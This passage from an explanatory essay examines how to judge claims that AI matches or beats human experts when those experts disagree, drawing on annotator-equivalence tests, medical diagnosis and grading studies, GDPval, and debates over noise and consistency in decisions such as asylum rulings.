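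The rule for passing matters as much as the margin. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborn babies, describes an earlier rule under which an AI passed if the confidence interval for the change in agreement included zero for at least one of the swaps. An AI can pass this kind of rule more easily in a small study, because small studies have wide intervals. In the example, the interval for the index includes zero. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1 to 5 points and exclude zero, although the AI would be no worse. The seizure researchers replaced the earlier rule with a margin. Olayinka, who had no agreed margin for the breast-cancer data, declined to treat intervals that included zero as evidence of equivalence.

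The seizure study also tried several standards, from matching the raters' average agreement to outperforming any one rater. An AI can pass one standard and fail another. In the example, the AI could replace C, who disagrees with colleagues most often, because the panel's agreement stays at 84%. It could not replace A, who disagrees least, because agreement would fall to 80%.

For measurements such as angles or ages, researchers use squared differences instead of agreement rates:

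equivalence index = average squared AI-human difference − average squared human-human difference

*Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* uses a version of this index to compare software with three physicians who estimate a child's skeletal maturity from hand X-rays. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, the upper limit for the square root of the index had to be below 3 degrees, a margin the researchers chose by consensus.

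If the readers' errors are independent, this index has a simple interpretation. Two experts differ from each other by twice the square of their noise, on average. The AI and an expert differ by the square of the expert's noise plus the AI's mean squared error, measured from the average that many such experts would give. Subtracting leaves

equivalence index = AI's mean squared error around the experts' average − experts' noise²

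An AI can replace an expert without increasing disagreement if it is at least as close to the experts' average as a typical expert is.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of human annotators. At least three people label the same cases, preferably 50 to 100 of them, and the researchers then follow these steps:

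1. Leave out one person, say expert A. For each case, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer as the AI, and the share who gave the same answer as A.
2. Give the AI a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's share is at least as high as the AI's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Subtract the AI's average number of points per case from A's, and test whether the gap is significantly smaller than a margin.
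4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts for whom the gap was significantly smaller than the margin. The AI passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The margin reflects the AI's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small tasks online. They reason that a slightly worse AI is more acceptable when the people it replaces are expensive and hard to find.

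In the example with three experts, the test with A left out depends on only 12 cases. When B and C disagree, A and the AI each match one of them, so they tie. When B and C agree, A and the AI score differently only if exactly one of them contradicts the pair. The AI alone does so in 9 cases, and A alone in 3.

| Expert left out | Expert's points per case | AI's points per case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
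| A | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

All three gaps are significantly smaller than a margin of 0.2, so the winning rate is 1. If the margin is 0.1, none of the gaps is significantly smaller after the correction, and the winning rate is 0.

The margin for experts is generous. If the AI had contradicted all three experts in 15 of the 76 cases on which they agreed (about one in five), instead of 9, and everything else had stayed the same, it would still have passed. This may be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews, but a hospital would want a smaller margin.

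Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten collections of human labels with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For nine of the ten collections, at least one model passed. On photographs of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a winning rate of 1 and GPT-4o had 0. The six people who labeled those photographs were undergraduates, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it could replace a dermatologist. The test also can't stop researchers from choosing weak annotators to make an AI look good, so Calderon's team asks them to report their annotators' qualifications and how well the annotators agree.

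Ties cause another problem when one answer is much more common than the others. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with the original articles, and 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. A program that always answered 5 would pass the test. Mistral-v3, a small model that gave mostly fives, did better on these ratings than any of the stronger models. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the rarer answers.

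Medical tests for rare problems have the same weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of advice on children's health in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When asked for a pass or fail instead, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe.

The three researchers and others later developed *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a version for collections in which different people label different cases. It replaces one human label per case with the AI's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the distance between the humans' alpha and 1, so an alpha of 0.9 may fall by 0.01 and an alpha of 0.6 by 0.04.

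Researchers tested 18 models on 20 collections. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used whichever prompt worked best for it. Part of the increase may be luck, since each model had up to five chances. One collection of small photographs of everyday objects had correct labels, and people were right about 94% of them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Passing is therefore good evidence of accuracy in a task that people mostly get right.

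### When the experts barely agree

If the experts agree poorly with one another, an AI can match them without being good at the task. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that an AI giving random answers never passed their test when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

In 2026, Misrai and colleagues audited 124 urology consultations with an AI that flagged possible problems in the transcripts. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only "slight to fair" agreement on which flags were meaningful, a description that usually means a kappa of 0.4 or less. The AI's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgment was the reference standard. An AI could also have agreed with these urologists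 as well as they agreed with each other without being much use to any of them.

The remedy depends on why the experts disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note records that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably disagree, such as whether the note is complete enough. For questions with a definite answer, they would have clinicians settle that answer and score the AI against it. They would test whether the AI's answer falls within the range of clinicians' judgments only for questions like completeness.

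Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, compared seven raters, two of them human (a non-expert and a professional annotation team) and five of them language models. The raters judged 90 of the astronomy research questions that AI systems and simple programs had proposed from papers published up to a cutoff date. They used the abstracts of later papers to decide whether scientists had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it themselves without resolving it, or ignored it.

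| Rater | Kappa with the non-expert | Kappa with the professional team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other human rater | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

All five models agreed with the professional team at least as well as the non-expert did, so each could be said to match human agreement. If both humans count equally, as in the interchangeability test, only GPT-4.1 reaches 0.17. Neither conclusion is reliable, because with 90 cases chance alone could move kappas like these by about 0.15 in either direction, and with two human raters nobody can tell which is the outlier. Mao concluded that the rating categories were at fault and that researchers should show people can apply them consistently before using them to judge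 any AI.

The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. A researcher who had tested the AI judges only against each other would have reported more than three times the agreement found among the humans.

Mao also ran a check that didn't require the human raters, giving GPT-4.1 the same research questions with later papers that belonged to other questions. The correct verdict was therefore nearly always that scientists had ignored the question. The share of questions that GPT-4.1 classified as taken up by scientists fell from 74% to 20%. It was responding to the evidence, but it was still wrong about a fifth of the time when the papers were unrelated to the question. When experts barely agree, testing an AI on cases with known answers can tell us more about it than measuring its agreement with the experts.

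### Why a better AI can fail

Neither test can show by itself that an AI is better than the experts, because both treat the experts' shared opinion as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI that always gives the majority answer gets the perfect score in their test, even when the majority is wrong.

An AI that is more accurate than the experts will usually agree well with them if their mistakes are independent. Suppose physicians estimating children's bone age have a noise of 5 months and no shared bias. An AI that is always exactly right has an equivalence index of 0 − 5², or −25, so replacing a physician with it reduces disagreement.

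Now suppose the physicians also overestimate bone age by 8 months on average. The perfect AI is 8 months from their average, so its index is 8² − 5², or 39. The square root is about 6 months, so a study with a margin of 3 months would reject the AI. An AI with the same 8-month bias and the same noise as the physicians would have an index of 0 and could pass, although its estimates would be as wrong as theirs.

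An AI that is too consistent can also fail some versions of these tests. Omar and colleagues describe the Statistical Turing Test, which requires that agreement stay about the same when the AI replaces a person. An AI fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the allowed margin. This requirement makes sense for a study of how people's opinions differ, but not for one that seeks the most reliable labels.

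To test for superiority, which requires an answer key, Calderon and colleagues replace the remaining experts with the correct answers and set the margin to zero. In their example, an AI scores 70 on an exam where three people scored 80, 80 and 20. The AI beats the people's average of 60, but its winning rate is only a third.

However, researchers need an answer key only for the disputed cases because, as with the child welfare calls, the other cases can't show who is more accurate. In the example with three experts, the disputed cases are the 33 in which the AI and the experts did not all give the same answer. In 9 of them, the AI contradicted all three experts, which lowered its score in both tests whether it was right or wrong.

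## How recent claims of AI superiority dealt with expert disagreement

When researchers know the right diagnosis for every case, most of the remaining doubt about a comparison concerns the people the AI was compared with. If experts grade the answers instead, their grading is another source of doubt. Reviews of medical AI studies have criticized weak human baselines since at least 2019, when one in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that few studies had tested AI and professionals on the same cases. In 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* a median of only four experts per comparison. Newer studies have improved on this, but unevenly.

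### MAI-DxO and the lone generalist

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system uses one language model to play five doctors, who debate which questions to ask, which tests to order and what the diagnosis is. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right about 83% of the time. Physicians working without references were right about 22% of the time, and those who could use textbooks and search the web about 36%, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

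The journal publishes these cases with their final diagnoses, so the answer key doesn't depend on a panel's vote. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, describes the test. A participant, human or AI, reads two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file replies, and makes up plausible results for tests the file doesn't mention. Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the true diagnosis.

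This grader is the weakest part of the reference standard. In the preprint, it was OpenAI's o3, the same model that powered the main version of MAI-DxO, and a model might favour answers that resemble its own. Microsoft's physicians checked o3's grades by assessing 112 diagnoses themselves, half from MAI-DxO and half from the human participants. They disagreed with o3 about whether a diagnosis was correct in only five cases, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict. Even if all five had been mistakes in MAI-DxO's favour, they would have raised its score on its 56 diagnoses by only nine points, and it led the physicians by 60.

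The 21 physicians in the preprint practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone through a text chat, completed an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. On average they diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly, and the best physician diagnosed 41%. A low-cost version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% on all 304 cases.

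Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. But 21 is enough to estimate how well the average generalist does on this test. Because the doctors averaged 19.9% and none scored above 41%, the standard deviation of their scores can be at most about 20 points, which would happen if roughly half scored 41% and the rest scored zero. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be only about 10% to 30%. MAI-DxO also beat all 21 doctors, so by the reasoning applied earlier to the three residents in the ReXVQA study, we can be 95% confident that it beats at least about 87% of physicians like these.

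The larger problem is which doctors took part. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, and they ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The choice could matter a great deal. If four physicians each had a 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, and their failures were independent, at least one of them would find it in 1 − 0.64⁴, or 83%, of cases, which is MAI-DxO's score. A real team of generalists would do worse than that, because some cases are too hard for all of them and a group can overrule the member who is right. A team that included the relevant specialist might do better.

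The panel that MAI-DxO imitates adds little to its accuracy, so having the doctors work alone did little to make the contest unfair. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal's cases without the simulated debate and 83.2% with it, according to a Chinese account of the study, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The debate's main benefit was to cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis from $8,409 to $5,430.

The *Science* version has a better human baseline than the preprint because it includes physicians who could look things up. They scored 36%, 14 points higher than those who couldn't, and MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 61 points to 47. Nori and colleagues had banned searching partly because the published cases are online. If some physicians found a case that way, 36% overestimates their ability, and MAI-DxO's real lead is larger.

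Another objection to the preprint was that the journal chooses cases for their difficulty. None of the patients were healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease in someone who has none. The published study partly deals with this by adding 325 emergency patients. 字母榜 reports that MAI-DxO was correct about 80% of the time on these patients, and physicians about 47%. The physicians were again mostly generalists working alone.

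Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as more than twice as accurate as "general physicians" at solving complex cases. The study supports that claim, because the lead is far too big to be explained by differences between the physicians or mistakes in the scoring. It would not support the same claim about "doctors", because nobody tested the specialists who would normally see these patients.

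### Two emergency doctors and a broader claim

In April 2026, *Science* published another comparison, of doctors with an early version of OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since replaced. According to the US magazine Reason, researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School ran several experiments. In one, o1 and two experienced hospital doctors suggested diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients. Using only what was known when the patients arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, and the doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had given them.

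The design has two strengths. The patients were real, with the gaps and clutter of real records. The graders were not the doctors being compared, and they did not know which answers came from the AI. But the study was small. The percentages correspond to 51 patients for whom o1 was right, against 42 and 38 for the doctors. o1's lead of nine patients over the better doctor is statistically significant only if there were at most 17 patients for whom one of them was right and the other wrong. The more such patients there were, the more easily chance could produce a gap of nine.

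The experiment is also limited by having only two doctors for comparison. By the same reasoning as for MAI-DxO, beating both of them shows with 95% confidence only that o1 is better than at least about 22% of such doctors. The experiment is decent evidence that o1 was better than these two doctors at this task, but weak evidence about emergency doctors as a group. Another experiment was limited by its number of cases rather than its number of doctors. Doctors had to decide what to do next in only five written cases, and o1 scored 89% against their 34%. The gap is large, but five cases can't represent everything a doctor has to decide.

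Emanuel and Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2026 that AI already surpasses doctors at several core tasks. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, objected. Their claim needs a sound comparison for each task, because being better at one task is little evidence of being better at another. The MAI-DxO study supports Emanuel and Khosla on working out difficult diagnoses from written information, provided that "doctors" means generalists working alone. The study included no physical examinations and no patients who were frightened, vague or wrong about their symptoms.

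Other core tasks, such as advising patients or writing reports, have no final diagnosis to check against, so the evidence consists mostly of experts' grades.

### Physicians grading health advice

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as asking for missing information or recognising an emergency. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Most pairs had two graders, and in 22.5% of pairs the graders did not all agree.

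Borgohain and Mariathas calculated that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the criterion applied for 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as what Kahneman calls pattern noise and occasion noise.

That interpretation overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two verdicts drawn at random from the whole collection would differ in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of pairs. Two verdicts on the same case differed about 22% of the time. Disagreement over the same case therefore accounts for 22/35, or about 62%, of the variance, which gives a kappa of about 0.38.

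| Source of variance | Borgohain and Mariathas | With the rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' strictness (level noise) | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 81.8% | about 60% |
| Real differences between answers | not separated | about 22% |

Even after the correction, pattern and occasion noise are much larger than level noise, so removing the harshest graders would help little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians whose verdicts were most out of line, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

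They also looked for features that predict which cases divide physicians, but medical specialty, answer length and the meaning of the text predicted almost nothing. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about two and a half times the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat, though these categories explain only about 3% of it.

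OpenAI also used its GPT-4.1 model to grade HealthBench answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. By the tests in the previous section, it might be able to replace one of them. With a kappa of about 0.38, however, a single verdict from a physician or GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is good. An average over thousands of verdicts from many physicians is much steadier, because most of the noise cancels out.

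### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Averaging helps less when experts disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They then rated each response on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm, using a detailed five-point scale.

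The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 over all the ratings, so only about 27% of the variance reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.525. By the same calculation, a study would need about 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.8. The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to people with suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer does the most damage, than about responses concerning attention disorders.

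The low correlation has several causes. One is that the responses came from capable models, and if most are fairly good, raters have little real variation to agree about. Another is that some raters were stricter than others. On "boundaries", which measures whether the AI makes its own limitations clear, one psychiatrist averaged 3.82, while another averaged 2.13 and gave 92% of the responses a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response deserved a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy.

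Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences come from coherent clinical philosophies rather than careless rating. The interviews make this convincing for boundaries. The two psychiatrists understood each other's evidence but wanted different things from an AI, so the average of their marks, about 3, matches neither one's standard.

The case is weaker for the ratings of harm. Jafari and colleagues describe the strictest psychiatrist as consistent because this person gave the lowest marks for quality and also saw the most potential harm, with average harm ratings above 4.7 out of 5. But elsewhere they explain that 5 is the best score on every scale. If that applies to harm, this psychiatrist thought the responses nearly harmless, and the researchers would need to rethink their claim that the ratings reflect a coherent philosophy. Averages this high are also easier to believe if they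 mean the responses were safe than if they mean almost every response was dangerous.

The study compared AI models with one another and included no human therapists, but its results matter for anyone planning to compare AI with therapists. Adding a disclaimer to every message would raise an AI's score a lot with one of these psychiatrists and only a little with another, so the choice of graders could decide whether the AI or the therapists score higher. Some of the criteria also wouldn't make sense for therapists, who can't be marked down for failing to mention being an AI.

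### Radiologists marking other radiologists' reports

MAIRA-X, an AI from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, drafts reports on chest X-rays, including the position of any tubes and catheters. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared MAIRA-X's reports with those that radiologists had written for the same patients. Each of the 600 examinations went to three of nine radiologists, who reviewed both reports without knowing which came from the AI and corrected anything they thought wrong. The analysis covers the 561 examinations for which all three reviews were usable.

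More than 80% of the errors and omissions were flagged by only one of the three reviewers, and the pattern was similar for the AI's reports and the radiologists'. Even when two reviewers changed the same sentence, they sometimes disagreed about the right correction. In one case, one reviewer found a minor error, another found a serious omission and the third found nothing to change.

Because disagreement among experts affects how serious the AI's mistakes look, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every report in which anyone had flagged a critical error (one that could affect the patient's care) and decided by majority which flags were justified.

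| Reports with a critical error | MAIRA-X | Original radiologists | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to individual reviewers | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.6 points | 1.5 |
| After the senior radiologists' review | 3.1% | 1.2% | 1.9 points | 2.6 |

The difference hardly changed, but the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.6. Mistaken flags explain this pattern. If reviewers wrongly flag the same small share of both kinds of report, both rates rise by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged and pulls the ratio towards 1. Reporting only the first row would make the AI look closer to the radiologists, in relative terms, than it was. The senior review could only remove flags, so any critical error that all three original reviewers had missed or treated as minor stayed out of the count.

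The size of the gap also depends on the unit counted. 97.4% of the AI's sentences were acceptable, compared with 97.7% of the radiologists', but 79.3% of the AI's reports needed no changes, compared with 84.6% of the originals.

Of the studies in this section that compare AI with professionals, this one handles disagreement best. The researchers measured how much the reviewers differed, repeated the central analysis with a stricter standard and published both results. They described the AI as slightly worse than the radiologists, as both results show, and proposed using it as an assistant whose drafts a radiologist would check. Many earlier studies found the AI ahead by a similar margin and called it superior.

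### Professionals judging professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to 44 occupations, from lawyers to engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and produced a finished product for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that product with an AI's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Newer models have passed 50%.

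Each task has one professional's work as its human baseline, and that work may be unusually good or bad for the occupation. It is probably better than a typical colleague's because the same person wrote the task and knew best what it required.

If ties count in the AI's favour and one comparison in ten is a tie, an AI exactly as good as the professionals will win 45% and tie 10%, for a total of 55%. A "wins or ties" score of 50% is therefore slightly below parity, and the gap grows with the share of ties.

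Two human graders agreed with each other on 71% of the comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the humans on 66%. Disagreement on this scale sounds like a reason to distrust an AI's victory, but it mostly works in the other direction. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and graders make independent mistakes. To agree 71% of the time, each must pick the better product about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71). If the AI's product is better in 80% of the pairs, the graders will prefer it in only about 69%:

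0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

Independent mistakes by graders shrink a real lead, and they can create a false one only by chance in a small sample. If the AI's product is better in exactly half of the pairs, for example, graders who make such mistakes will still prefer it in about half. A false lead can also come from a preference that the graders share and that has little to do with quality. OpenAI noted that Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout. A client may value that, but it is a different advantage from getting the law or the figures right.

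### How large a lead must be

No single number of points is enough in every study. The lead an AI needs depends on how much the experts vary and how many of them there are. For comparators, let s be the standard deviation of their scores and n their number. The smallest lead over the average that differences between comparators can't easily explain is then

smallest convincing lead ≈ t × s / √n

where t is a multiplier for 95% confidence. It is 12.7 for two people, 4.3 for three, 3.2 for four and 2.1 for 21. The formula assumes that the comparators resemble a random sample of their profession. It also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases, which calls for the methods described earlier.

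The same formula works for graders if each of them marks both the AI's work and the humans'. A harsh grader is then harsh to both sides, so strictness cancels out. In this case, s is the standard deviation of the lead each grader gives the AI. If different graders mark the two sides, strictness no longer cancels. In HealthBench, the rates at which physicians said yes had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so a nine-point gap between two physicians who marked different work would be unremarkable.

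| Comparison | Whose differences count | AI's lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO (2025 preprint) | 21 physicians tested | 60 points | at most 10 points |
| o1 with emergency patients | 2 physicians tested | 14 points | about 33 points |
| AI audiologist built on GPT-5 | 4 graders | 1.35 on a five-point scale | 1.1 to 1.4 |

MAI-DxO's lead is six times what a claim about physicians in general requires, even on the most pessimistic assumption about how much the physicians varied. The lead of o1 over the average of the two doctors is less than half of what such a claim requires. The multiplier for two doctors is as large as 12.7 because they may have scored similarly by luck.

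The last row is the audiology study by Li and colleagues, in which one grader put the AI 0.64 points ahead and another put it 2.34 ahead. If the four graders' leads averaged 1.35, the other two must have averaged about 1.2. This limits how much the four can vary and gives the range in the table. The AI's lead is only just large enough, even though it looked very large and the AI won all 58 cases. Adding more cases would hardly change that, but adding four graders who varied as much as the first four would reduce the lead needed to about 0.6 or 0.7.

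*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared lung cancer research plans that AI produced with and without a package of ready-made instructions. Two experts rated 21 plans on a seven-point scale, without knowing how the AI had produced them. Plans made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average. Their intraclass correlation was −0.15, which means no measurable agreement. The researchers, who work for the company behind the package, did not treat the result as confirmation that the package improved the plans.

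Their conclusion is right, but comparing the lead with the gap between two experts is a poor general rule, because the gap is for a single plan and the lead is an average over many. If hundreds of experts had rated thousands of plans, a lead of 0.39 could be reliable even though any two of them still differed by 0.67 on a typical plan. In HealthBench, physicians disagree about more than one case in five. Even so, if two AI systems each received 5,000 independent verdicts from the same broad pool of physicians, a difference of about two points in the share of criteria met would be enough to tell them apart.

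A preference shared by all the graders is an exception. If they all like long, neatly formatted answers, they will all put the AI ahead by a similar amount, so s will be small and the lead will look secure. Neither a larger lead nor more graders of the same kind would reveal the problem. Researchers can test for it by putting both sides' answers into the same length and format before grading, or by having the graders also mark some cases with known answers, to see whether the answers they prefer are correct.

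## Whether consistency makes an AI better than inconsistent experts

Disagreement among experts can be a reason to prefer AI, though studies that compare the two usually treat it as an obstacle to measurement. If two asylum judges in the same court would decide most claims differently, the court is failing applicants, whichever judge is right. Software that gave the same answer to the same claim would end that unfairness, and nobody would need to know the right answers to see the improvement.

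In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that greater consistency would reduce error. Because mean squared error equals bias² plus noise², noise (unwanted variation in judgments) adds to error whatever the right answers are. They write, in a passage quoted in Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), that reducing noise cuts overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount, though strictly the squares have to fall by the same amount. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, adds that algorithms prevent unequal treatment because they eliminate noise. The economist Arnold Kling concludes in an Econlib review of *Noise* that reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines, and that machines will be better at it.

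In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein discusses a model that outperformed judges at deciding whom to release on bail. With the model's help, the strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein attributes this to the model being less biased and "not at all noisy". But researchers could tell that the model was better only because they could check its predictions against defendants' later behaviour. The example doesn't show that a consistent system is better when no such check exists.

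### The argument in numbers

Suppose underwriters price the same insurance policy. Their quotes are right on average but have a standard deviation of $1,000. An AI gives nearly the same quote every time, about $800 too high. Errors in the table are in hundreds of dollars.

| Who sets the price | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underwriter | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| AI | 8 | 2 | 68 |
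| Average of two independent underwriters | 0 | 7.1 | 50 |
| Average of four independent underwriters | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The AI is more accurate than a single underwriter but less accurate than the average of any two underwriters' quotes. Asking the AI four times and averaging its quotes would reduce its error only from 68 to 65, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

The AI's advantage over a single underwriter depends on its bias, which nobody can measure without knowing the right price. If the bias were 10 instead of 8, the AI's error would be 104, higher than the underwriter's. A noise audit would give the same results in both cases.

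The AI is certain to beat a single expert if its average answer matches the experts' average and its answers are less noisy, because their biases are then equal, whatever the right answer is. An auditor can check whether these conditions hold by giving the same cases to the AI and to many experts. The experts' average would be just as good, but the AI is cheaper to consult on each new case.

Yes-or-no decisions don't have this guarantee, because a court must either grant a claim or deny it. Suppose six judges in ten would grant a certain kind of asylum claim, and a system always follows the majority. If those claims should be granted, the system is right every time and a randomly assigned judge is right 60% of the time. If they should be denied, the system is always wrong and the judge is right 40% of the time. Removing the noise improves accuracy only if the majority is right more often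 than not.

Averaging experts can fail too. If the four underwriters learned from the same manual, they may misprice the same policies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error of their average is 100 × (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 70, which is higher than the AI's. If they all overprice by $800, adding more underwriters can't bring the error below 64. Group discussion can also make opinions less independent. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a meeting in which the boss gives an estimate first and everyone else drifts towards it.

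### One mistake for everyone

A system that treats like cases alike also repeats its mistakes on every similar case, which matters when people can appeal. Suppose each judge recognises 70% of the people who deserve asylum, judges err independently, and anyone who loses can go before a second judge. The first judge rejects 30% of deserving applicants and the second rejects 30% of those, so 9% lose both times. An AI that recognises 80% is better than either judge, but if it also hears the appeals and makes the same mistakes, 20% of deserving applicants lose. The comparison is incomplete because second hearings also help people who don't qualify, but it is a good reason to send appeals from an AI to somebody else.

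A second AI may not give an independent opinion, even if it comes from a different developer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the text, so they knew the correct answer. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%, and models from different developers kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any group of people. The models were more consistent and more accurate than lawyers, but their mistakes fell mostly on people who had made unusual deals.

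Sibony responds to worries about bias by proposing to check algorithms for it instead of rejecting them. Correcting an algorithm fixes the mistake for everyone, while correcting one judge doesn't change the others. This is a good answer for contracts or bail, where researchers can find the mistakes, but a much weaker one for asylum, where a consistent mistake could go unnoticed for years.

### Disagreement over values

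Kahneman and colleagues accept that their error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, which have no true value to measure error from, though they still object to noise in them. But if experts disagree because they hold different and defensible values, as the psychiatrists rating AI responses did, it is less clear that the variation is a fault.

Defenders of consistency can reply that even if two judges' views are both defensible, chance should not decide which one an applicant faces. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote Attorney General Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend largely on the personality of whichever judge got the case. An agency could instead choose one standard openly and apply it to everyone.

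In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, his response to the *Refugee Roulette* study, the law professor Stephen Legomsky doubts that making the asylum system consistent would be worth the harm it could cause. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) quotes his conclusion that we must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". He feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by firing judges whom officials considered outliers, which would make the remaining judges less independent. The firing of lenient judges in San Francisco in 2025 suggests that his fear was reasonable.

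Legomsky was writing about control over human judges, but his worry is more serious if an AI decides cases. An official who wants more denials from several hundred judges has to replace or intimidate many of them, and some will resist. If a single AI system decided the cases, the official could change its instructions and affect every decision the next morning. Using an AI only to flag decisions that differ sharply from those of other judges would carry less of this risk, because people would still decide the cases.

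### Language models and federal judges

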